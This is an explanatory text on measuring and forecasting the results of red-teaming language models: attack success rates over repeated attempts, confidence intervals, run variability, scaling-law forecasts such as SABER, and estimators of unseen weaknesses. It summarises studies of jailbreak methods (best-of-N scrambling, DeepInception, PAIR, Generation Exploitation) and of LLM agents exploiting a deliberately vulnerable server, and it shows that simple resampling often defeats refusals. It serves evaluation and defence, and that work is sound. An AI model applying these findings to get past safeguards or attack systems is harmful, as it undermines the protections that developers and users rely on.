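Recall is the only one of these measures that compares what the search found with what was there to find. For example, in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) set up an ordinary server with three flaws: a web shop with a database vulnerability, a login with a weak password, and a file service that let anyone in. Four language models attacked it 100 times each. By Erdem's counts, an average run exploited 90% of the flaws with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83% with GPT-4o-mini, 64% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 55% with a small Qwen model.

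These flaws were deliberately simple, so high recall on them is weak evidence that the same attackers would find subtle ones. In the invented log, if the developer had planted four flaws and two of them were among the five weaknesses found, recall would be 50%. The developer would then know that the search can miss flaws, but how well the 50% figure applied to natural flaws would depend on how closely the planted ones resembled them.

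### A published discovery rate

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define a discovery rate as the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. They report it with five other metrics:

- coverage, the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the search found something;
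- the distribution of severity scores;
- the false positive rate, which experts estimate by checking a sample;
- reproducibility, or how often a vulnerability appears again in independent trials;
- novelty, or distance from the starting prompts and from published attack patterns.

Wei and colleagues' attack generator starts from a curated set of prompts, has a language model write new ones for each category, and mutates the most promising. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories. With the same query budget, an older automated attacker called AdvPrompter found 23, fixed templates 18, three human experts 12, and random prompts 5. Wei and colleagues classify 21 of the 47 as high-severity and 12 as novel, and report 89% accuracy for their automated detector. Their severity score is a weighted average of potential harm, which counts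 for 40%, and breadth, novelty and reproducibility, which make up the rest. A familiar flaw can therefore score lower than an equally harmful new one.

The paper's main result is a discovery rate 3.9 times that of the human experts. This matches the ratio of the two discovery counts, 47 to 12, at equal numbers of queries. The ratio of discoveries per hour could be very different, because the program can process about 120 prompts a minute, more than a person can. Wei and colleagues plot hourly rates separately and estimate an average cost of $12.50 per vulnerability.

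The rate also falls as the search gets longer. The generator found 47 vulnerabilities with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit. Doubling the limit therefore cut the number found per 1,000 prompts from 47 to about 25. The rate falls in the invented log too. A random tenth of its attempts would contain about 2.4 of the five weaknesses on average, or 12 per 1,000 queries. A random half would contain about four, or 4 per 1,000, and the full log has 2.5 per 1,000. The target and the attacker are the same in all three cases, so a developer can lower the discovery rate just by searching for longer.

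A high count can also come from a narrow search. When Wei and colleagues stopped requiring the generator to cover all six categories, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of them.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, so the chance of at least one success is

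1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

The chance that an attack works at least once grows quickly with the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of working per attempt has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

In the invented log, 3% of attempts succeeded and the attacker broke 12 of the 100 scenarios, far fewer than the 46 or so expected from putting *p* = 0.03 and *k* = 20 into the formula. The successes were all in those 12 scenarios, where attempts worked 25% of the time on average. Once one attempt has broken a scenario, further successes there add nothing to ASR@20. The 60 successes could have come from as few as three scenarios or as many as 60, so with the same 3% success rate per attempt, ASR@20 could be anywhere from 3% to 60%.

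The formula can still describe each scenario if each has its own *p*. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which the success probability varies between requests. If attempts within each scenario are independent, putting the average *p* into the formula gives an upper limit on the expected share of broken scenarios. The expected share reaches that limit only if every scenario is equally hard.

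*GreyZone* shows the same concentration in real tests. It ran four automated red-teaming services against 46 scenarios, three times each, and used logs and application data to check whether each attack had worked. The three best services each succeeded in 35 of their 138 runs, or 25.4%. If every scenario had been equally hard, each of these services should have broken about 58% of them at least once in three tries. The best two each broke 15 of the 46, or 33%. Every service broke the same seven scenarios on all three tries, and no service ever broke 28 of the others.

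### Calculating ASR@*k* from stored attempts

A tester who has made 20 attempts per scenario may want the result for five, perhaps to compare it with somebody else's test. Using only the first five attempts would waste most of the data. Estimating each scenario's *p* as *c*/*n* and putting it into the formula above gives an answer that is too low on average. In the invented log, this method gives an ASR@20 of 10.4%, although the attacker broke 12% of the scenarios within 20 attempts.

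An unbiased method is to imagine drawing *k* of the *n* stored attempts at random, without putting any back. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, there are C(*n*, *k*) possible draws, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain no success. The estimate, which Zhang and colleagues also use, is therefore

ASR@*k* = the average over all scenarios of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

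If fewer than *k* attempts failed, every draw contains a success and the scenario counts as 1. For *k* = 5, a scenario with one success in 20 counts as 0.25, and one with five successes counts as 0.81. Averaging over all 100 scenarios gives the middle column:

| Attempts per scenario | Estimate from the log | If every attempt had a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 14.1% |
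| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 45.6% |

The method works only for *k* up to *n*, and going further requires a model of how the success probabilities vary. The attempts also have to be interchangeable, which they aren't if the attacker learns during the search, because its later attempts use knowledge it didn't have for the earlier ones. For such an attacker, the tester can report the share of scenarios broken by attempt *k*, with the attempts kept in their original order. Stopping at the first success is also a problem, because the log then doesn't show how many of the remaining attempts would have worked.

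Zhang and colleagues found a less obvious problem in their own experiment. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt for a given request, and they had set the target's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero and fixed the random seed. The hundred stored "attempts" per request were therefore close to one attempt copied a hundred times. The individual responses were all real, and none looked wrong. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

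They recommend checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to a request by the number of attempts. After the repair, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio isn't always a sign of an error, since a filter may send the same refusal to every request it blocks.

### What a rate estimates

A developer could truthfully report the invented test's success rate as 3%, which estimates how often one attack works, or as 12%, which estimates how often at least one of 20 works. Chouldechova and colleagues explain such differences through the estimand, the quantity the tester is trying to estimate. Defining it for a jailbreak test means specifying what counts as success, which population of harmful requests matters, what the attacker can do, and how to combine several attempts into one result.

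They argue that a comparison between two rates is sound if comparing their estimands makes sense, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its estimand. A judge's errors can violate the second condition even when both tests use the same judge. Violations of the first are easier to see in medicine, where it would make no sense to call one treatment better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on another.

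Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar comparison in a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes the settings by which a model picks its words. The paper reported that the attack succeeded on 89% of requests against the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. GCG optimized its string for 500 steps and then got one reply.

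A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the 89% and 31% don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries too, by testing the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

They then reran part of the experiment to see whether the settings mattered. For each of 100 requests, they collected 49 replies under each setting. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures, which make replies more random, made many requests less likely to work but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. The average therefore hardly moved, while more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

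#### Giving the baseline the same budget

If extra attempts alone can raise a success rate, the natural baseline for an attack is the original request, sent unaltered the same number of times. A comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 tries per request but sent the unaltered requests only once. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 31% of the unaltered requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others less than 60%.

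The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% may not mean much. Some of the requests also asked for things that the policies probably allow, which makes success easier. But Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with stricter judging. They sent 50 plainly harmful requests to the same model at their software's default temperature. None succeeded with one reply per request, but with 100 replies, 50% succeeded at least once according to a language-model judge, and about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading. Repetition alone produced these successes, without any attack, so a refusal on the first try is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

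Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing their budgets. One attack, rewriting, repeatedly rephrases a request, and the other, DeepInception, wraps it in layers of fiction. Against Vicuna, an older open model, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, and DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both were allowed up to five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The smaller budget also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, and having fewer starting points may explain part of the change.

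#### Other differences behind the same name

Attack success rates can differ in other ways besides the number of attempts. Researchers test an attack either on the requests they used to tune it or on new ones, and they use either one template for all requests or a separate attack for each. Chouldechova and colleagues note that "Top-1" has no fixed meaning. In one paper it meant that at least one attack worked on a request, and in another it meant the success rate of the single best attack over all requests.

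An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how far the best result lies above the average across all tested settings, along with the share of requests that at least one setting broke. A defender who sees only the best setting's result cannot tell how typical it is or which requests that setting misses. A single tool can also miss scenarios that others break. In the *GreyZone* tests, the four services together broke 18 scenarios, while the best two broke 15 each.

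Rates for different types of harm are especially hard to compare. A model may fail 30% of a company's fraud tests and 10% of its weapons tests because the fraud requests were easier to get past its training. Chouldechova and colleagues say the comparison would make sense if both sets came from real users' requests, since the rates would then describe how often the deployed model fails on each type of harm. Most test sets are lists that researchers wrote, not samples from a larger population, so it is unclear what their success rates estimate.

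### Tracking one system under a fixed protocol

Most of these problems arise when people compare different attacks, test sets or papers. A developer who runs the same scenarios, attacker, budget and judge on each new version of one model measures the same quantity each time. The choices can still be arbitrary, but their effects partly cancel out when the developer compares versions, so a change in the rate can be visible even if every measured rate is too high or too low.

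Some evidence suggests that relative results hold up better than absolute ones. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested PAIR, TAP, best-of-N and a fourth attack against five models. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, but PAIR still did better than TAP, and TAP better than best-of-N. The order also stayed the same across random seeds. Nguyen and colleagues saw a reversal because they changed the budgets, which a fixed protocol would not allow.

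Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a valid measure can track something over time, but warn that repeating a procedure doesn't make it valid. Their example is a developer who tests two versions of a model on the same benchmark without knowing that the second version was trained on it. The procedure is identical, but the second score doesn't measure the same ability as the first. The risk is greater in red-teaming, because developers often deliberately train models on successful attacks.

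The rate also depends on whether the developer reruns the same attacks or uses the same attacker to search for new ones. Wei and colleagues propose turning validated discoveries into regression tests, which a developer reruns on every new version to check that old faults haven't returned. Suppose the next version in the invented example blocks all 60 of the attacks that worked before, but a fresh search by the same generator still breaks ten scenarios. The success rate of the stored attacks has fallen from 100% to zero, but ASR@20 has fallen only from 12% to 10%, so new attacks are not much harder to find than before.

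No protocol can stay fixed forever, since an attacker that was strong a year ago may now find almost nothing. When the developer replaces an attacker, they should run both the old and new ones on at least one version of the target, much as Wallace and colleagues did with their saved copies. Chouldechova and colleagues add that valid comparisons sometimes require different procedures. For example, a test of toxic language in Canada needs separate English and French materials based on one definition.

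### How uncertain the rates are

A different set of 100 scenarios would probably not have produced exactly 12 broken ones. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty. If a tester kept drawing new sets of scenarios and calculating an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a proportion *p* observed in *n* scenarios, the Wilson interval is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

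where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 100, it runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. A developer who had hoped to stay below 10% can't tell from this test whether the model does.

The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a range of 5.6% to 18.4%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because the textbook formula works poorly for rates near zero or one, which are common in this field. If the attacker had broken none of the 100 scenarios, the textbook interval would have zero width, implying certainty that the true rate was zero. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 3.7%.

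#### Attempts within a scenario are not independent

The 2,000 attempts in the log are not independent. The 20 attempts in each scenario share a task, a goal and a place for the attack, so if one succeeds, the others are more likely to succeed. The dependence is even stronger if the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

Treating the attempts as independent makes the success rate per attempt look far too precise. With *n* = 2,000, the Wilson interval around 3% runs from 2.3% to 3.8%. Using the spread of success rates across the 100 scenarios instead gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points and an interval of roughly 0.8% to 5.2%. The 2,000 attempts are only about as informative as 230 independent ones. Adding scenarios would improve precision much more than adding attempts in the same scenarios.

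These intervals account for the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. That uncertainty disappears if the developer cares only about these 100, perhaps because they are the only tasks the product performs, but rerunning the attacker on the same 100 could still produce a different result.

### Variation between runs

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran one attack against the same undefended model with three random seeds. Agreement between runs, measured by the correlation coefficient φ, averaged 0.62, where 1 means two runs broke exactly the same cases and about 0 means they agreed only as often as chance would predict. Grading one set of responses twice gave an agreement of 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack search, not the grading.

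A developer tracking a system has to allow for this variation between runs. If the attacker in the invented log were as repeatable as that one, two runs against an unchanged target might each break 12 scenarios but share only about eight. About four scenarios would then seem fixed and about four others newly broken.

When a new version does better, comparing results scenario by scenario can help show whether the improvement is more than chance. Suppose the number of broken scenarios falls from 12 to six. The Wilson intervals for the two versions overlap, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many scenarios changed in each direction. If six became safe and none became vulnerable, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If nine became safe and three became vulnerable, the figure would be about 15%.

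*GreyZone* reports a ranking that changed between repetitions. Its scoring gave partial credit for incomplete leaks of protected data, which separated the three services that had tied on successes. Over three repetitions, PyRIT averaged 10.50 out of 46 and Dreadnode 10.42. PyRIT's totals ranged from 10.25 to 10.75, and Dreadnode's from 8.50 to 12.50. PyRIT scored higher in two repetitions and Dreadnode in the other, so a tester who ran each service once could have picked either as the better one.

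A tester with several runs can include both sources of uncertainty in one interval. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) uses a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from its own results. Each of 10,000 rounds draws a random set of attacker runs and a random set of test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the success rates. The spread of these rates gives the interval. The study kept its three attacker models fixed, so the interval doesn't account for how a different attacker model might perform.

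#### Four hundred runs against one server

Erdem's study of the server with three planted flaws shows how much a single run can mislead. Earlier studies of this kind had typically reported between one and ten runs per model. Out of Erdem's 100 runs per model, each limited to 25 steps, the number that exploited each number of flaws was:

| Flaws exploited | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini |
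|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| One | 6 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Two | 2 | 36 | 7 | 38 |
| All three | 61 | 25 | 85 | 56 |

A tester who ran the Qwen model once could have reported a recall anywhere from zero to 100%. Even after 100 runs, the Wilson interval for its rate of complete success spans about 18% to 34%. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. Thirty runs give an interval of about ±18 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, which is enough to detect a large difference between two models, such as 75% against 35%. Moderate differences need closer to 100 runs.

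How runs fail can matter as much as how often. Qwen ended 52 of its runs too early by reporting that the task was finished, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23. A larger step budget might have helped GPT-4o-mini, but it would have done little for Qwen.

Server errors lowered Claude's result. It exploited the database flaw in 84% of the first 50 runs but only 54% of the last 50, while the other three models showed no such decline. An early draft of the study attributed many of the failures to Claude refusing to attack. Erdem rechecked the logs and found that all 91 apparent refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. These errors had cut short 39 of the 100 runs. Averaging over more runs would not have corrected the mistake, because the program that ran the attacks recorded server errors and refusals in the same way.

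## Estimating what a larger search would find

An attacker may keep trying after a developer's test budget runs out. A developer who has made 20 attempts in each of 100 scenarios may therefore want to know how many of those scenarios would break within 1,000 attempts each. That forecast depends on how the probability of success varies between scenarios. The developer may also want to know whether a longer search would find new kinds of weakness, and that estimate depends on how often each known kind has turned up.

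### Why equal success rates can diverge

If attempts on a scenario are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the scenario remains unbroken after *N* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*. A scenario that breaks half the time will almost certainly break within ten attempts, and further attempts won't increase the number of scenarios broken. After 1,000 attempts, most of the scenarios still unbroken are ones where attacks succeed less than once in a thousand tries. The result of a long search therefore depends mainly on how many scenarios have very small success probabilities, and the average success rate is a poor guide to that number.

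The three invented models in this table all have a success rate of 1% at one attempt:

| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario equally hard | Moderate spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 91.0% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 50.2% |

The success probabilities in the last two columns follow Beta distributions with parameters (1, 99) and (0.1, 9.9). In the last column, a few scenarios break easily, while more than half break less than once in 10,000 attempts. A test with one attempt per scenario could not distinguish these models.

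The ranking of real attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* compared the random letter scrambling used in best-of-N with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per request, but scrambling had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts per request, scrambling had broken 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM 75.2%.

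### The power law and where it comes from

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate of best-of-N roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR@*N*) ≈ *aN*⁻*ᵇ*,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. They fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts per request and used it to forecast the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text, and after 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates.

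The power law is surprising because each request's chance of surviving falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by the spread of success probabilities across requests. The easy requests break early, so the remaining ones are harder on average and the overall curve falls more slowly. They proved that the curve follows a power law with exponent *b* at large *N* if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to *pᵇ*⁻¹, and that the converse holds under mild conditions.

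This also explains an exception in the best-of-N data. The success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, and attacks succeeded on every request within the budget. The model had no group of requests on which attacks almost always failed, which would have slowed the rise.

### SABER

If the spread of success probabilities determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a short search and calculate the rest. SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk), published in January 2026, does this by assuming that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. The density at a success probability *θ* is then proportional to

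*θ*^(*α* − 1) (1 − *θ*)^(*β* − 1).

To find the share of scenarios that survive *N* attempts, multiply this by (1 − *θ*)*ᴺ* and average over *θ*. The multiplication only changes *β* to *β* + *N*, so the average has an exact formula:

1 − ASR@*N* = Γ(*α* + *β*) Γ(*β* + *N*) / [Γ(*β*) Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *N*, the ratio Γ(*β* + *N*)/Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*) approaches *N*^(−*α*), which gives the scaling law

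ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)] *N*^(−*α*).

The parameter *α* therefore sets how quickly the share of unbroken scenarios falls as the number of attempts grows. Ten times as many attempts cut that share by 90% if *α* is 1, but by only about 20% if *α* is 0.1.

SABER chooses the values of *α* and *β* that make the observed counts of successes most likely. A scenario with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a low success probability, but not of a probability of zero. The most accurate version of the method also starts from the measured result at *n* attempts, so that it needs only *α* from the fit:

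1 − ASR@*N* ≈ (1 − ASR@*n*) (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

If 40% of scenarios survive 100 attempts and *α* is 0.5, for example, about 13% should survive 1,000.

The researchers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attackers, two target models and two judges, for 12 combinations in all. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that puts each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula. The simpler method was less accurate because it treats a request with no successes so far as one that will never succeed. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, from a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. In half of the combinations, the true rate was above 97%, which made a close forecast easier. The average error in the other half was 2.5 points.

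In the invented log used earlier, 12 of 100 scenarios broke within 20 attempts. Fitting a Beta distribution to that log gives an *α* of about 0.04. SABER would forecast that about 20% of the scenarios would break within 200 attempts and 25% within 1,000. The uncertainty in *α* alone gives the 25% forecast a 95% interval of very roughly 16% to 34%, and the initial 12% is uncertain too. The forecast applies only to that attacker, target, judge and set of scenarios, since changing any of them can change *α*.

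#### Spending attempts where they help the forecast

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a Beta distribution to the counts. They explain that this works better than drawing a line through the early part of the curve because the points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and because some points are much more precise than others. The early part may also follow a different exponent from the later part.

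They suggest making more attempts on hard scenarios, since attacks on the easy ones will succeed anyway. For a simple estimator of the success rate after *k* attempts, their formula assigns the most attempts to scenarios with a success probability near 1/(2*k*), or one in 2,000 when *k* is 1,000. A tester doesn't know these probabilities in advance, so the proposed algorithm keeps choosing the scenario that looks hardest so far and has had the fewest attempts. In simulations, this helped most when a few hard scenarios were mixed in with many easy ones. On the real datasets, they had difficulty isolating the benefit.

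#### Does the exponent stay the same?

A Beta distribution is mathematically convenient, but success probabilities may not follow one. *Escaping Alignment* instead uses an approximately log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising as the search gets longer. A forecast with a fixed exponent therefore predicts too many survivors.

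The study tested this with 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen models. Most of its attacks added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. It fitted both distributions to results with up to 100 variations of each request, then checked their forecasts against a separate run of 10,000 variations. The log-normal forecast of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta forecasts on the two models. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so SABER may be good enough for a modest extrapolation.

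The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, and the curve eventually began to fall exponentially. *Escaping Alignment* attributes the exponential fall to the limited number of test requests, whereas earlier work had interpreted it as a change in the scaling law. Once attacks have succeeded on all the other requests, the curve depends on the single hardest one, whose chance of withstanding every attempt falls exponentially. The exponential fall began sooner with smaller random subsets of the requests. The far end of a measured curve may therefore depend more on which requests the tester included than on the model.

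Both distributions also imply that every request will break eventually. With stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests did not break, and the data can't show whether they would have broken after a million attempts or not at all. If a filter blocks some attacks completely, the true curve will level off while both forecasts keep rising.

The forecasts also carry over the judge's mistakes, because they predict the judge's verdicts rather than actual harm. The method predicted each judge's later verdicts well, but in a human audit, only 14% of the replies flagged by the study's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge.

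### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

SABER forecasts what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same requests. A company with millions of users also faces new requests, some of which may be more dangerous than any it has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic to forecast this risk. The method uses the queries most likely to succeed, whereas SABER's long-run forecast depends on the scenarios least likely to break.

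They first measure each query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the target responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten scores and extend it. If the line reaches a share of one in 100,000 at some score, they expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to have about that score.

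To test the method, the researchers generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusals. Sampling thousands of replies to every query would have taken a lot of computation, so in most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a model can calculate in a single pass.

One method used the ten highest scores from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method.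 Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts but estimates each query's risk more efficiently. It uses 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to model the risk from the other 70%.

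Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose between spending a red-teaming budget on a few queries written by an expensive model and spending it on many written by a cheap one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

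The method requires future queries to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which rules out attackers who adapt to the target. Kazdan et al. and *Escaping Alignment* also exclude adaptive attacks, because an attacker that learns from each attempt does not have a constant chance of success. A tester could get around this by treating each full run of an adaptive attack such as PAIR as one attempt and restarting it from the beginning many times. SABER could then forecast the effect of more restarts, but not of longer runs or of carrying lessons from one run to the next.

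### How many kinds of weakness are still unseen

A success rate can rise because the same weakness causes failures in more scenarios. To see whether new kinds of weakness are still appearing, a tester can plot the number of distinct weaknesses found against the number of attempts. This discovery curve usually rises quickly, then flattens as the search keeps finding the same weaknesses. Its expected slope at any point is the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new weakness.

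The standard estimate of this chance is the Good–Turing estimator, which grew out of the cryptographic work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing during the Second World War. Suppose that one attempt reveals weakness *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The first *n* attempts miss it and the next one finds it with probability

*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)*ⁿ*.

Adding this up over all the weaknesses gives the chance that the next attempt finds something new. The expected number of weaknesses seen exactly once in *n* attempts is the sum of

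*npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n* − 1).

After division by *n*, each term in the second sum differs from the matching term in the first only by a factor of 1 − *pᵢ*, which is close to one for a rare weakness. The chance that the next attempt finds a new kind of weakness is therefore about

*f*₁/*n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

The 2,000 attempts in the invented log revealed five kinds of weakness, which turned up 40, 12, 6, 1 and 1 times. Two kinds appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is 2/2,000, or 0.1%. Another 1,000 attempts should reveal about one new kind, or slightly fewer, because this chance falls as the search continues.

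Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, proved that when the attempts are independent, the mean squared error is about 0.608/*n* in the worst case. For 2,000 attempts, that is a typical error of 1.7 percentage points, far larger than the estimate of 0.1%. The worst case requires thousands of equally likely kinds, which doesn't resemble the log. Putting the log's counts into Skorski's more detailed formula gives a typical error of about 0.07 points, so the estimate is still only rough.

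#### A lower bound on the number of kinds

The Good–Turing estimate is a probability, not a number of weaknesses. An unseen 0.1% could be one kind that works once in 1,000 attempts or a hundred kinds that each work once in 100,000. The statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound on the total number of kinds in 1984. If *S* is the number of kinds seen and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice, the total is at least about

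*S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

The reason is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies, when applied to the expected counts, that the square of *f*₁ is at most about 2*f*₂ times the number of unseen kinds. The two sides are equal if all the rare kinds are equally likely. If some are much rarer than others, the true number of unseen kinds can be far above the bound.

No kind appeared exactly twice in the log, so the formula would divide by zero. A bias-corrected version avoids this:

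*S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/[2(*f*₂ + 1)].

The estimate is 5 + 2/2, or about six kinds, which suggests that at least one remains unseen. But with so few rare kinds, a single attempt can change the estimate. If one of the two rarest weaknesses had turned up a second time, the estimate would have been five, with no sign of anything left to find.

#### When nothing has succeeded

If no attack has succeeded, no kind of weakness has appeared once, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. A tester can instead ask how high the success rate could be without making the empty result too surprising. Setting the chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about

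3/*n*.

After 2,000 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker would still have about a 78% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts.

When a tester makes 20 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, counting scenarios is safer than counting attempts, because attempts within a scenario are not independent. The tester can then conclude only that the attacker would break less than about 3% of similar scenarios with the same number of attempts at each.

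### From software fuzzing to undiscovered defects

Software testers faced this problem before language-model testers did. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another program to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a tester who stops a fuzzer after a week to an ecologist who has collected insects in a rainforest. Both have a sample that contains the common species but misses many of the rare ones. *STADS* treats each input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species, so testers can use ecologists' estimators.

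The species can be the different paths that inputs take through the program's code instead of bugs, so the tester has rare species to count even if the fuzzer has found no bugs. If every new bug would also appear as a new species, the chance of finding a bug can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. The tester can therefore estimate the remaining risk without having found any failures.

Böhme tested the estimators on six security-critical programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The fuzzer, AFL, bases new inputs on earlier ones that reached new parts of the program, so its samples are not independent. The estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the search got longer. This is encouraging for other adaptive searches, but it may not carry over to language models, because a fuzzer makes millions of small changes while a language model can switch to a completely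 different strategy after one reply.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people who try software before its release. If *s* defects appear in exactly one of *n* reports, the paper uses *s*/*n* as an upper bound on the chance that a user will encounter a defect nobody has reported yet. Because these counts depend on how people use the software rather than on how a fuzzer generates inputs, they are more relevant to a decision about release.

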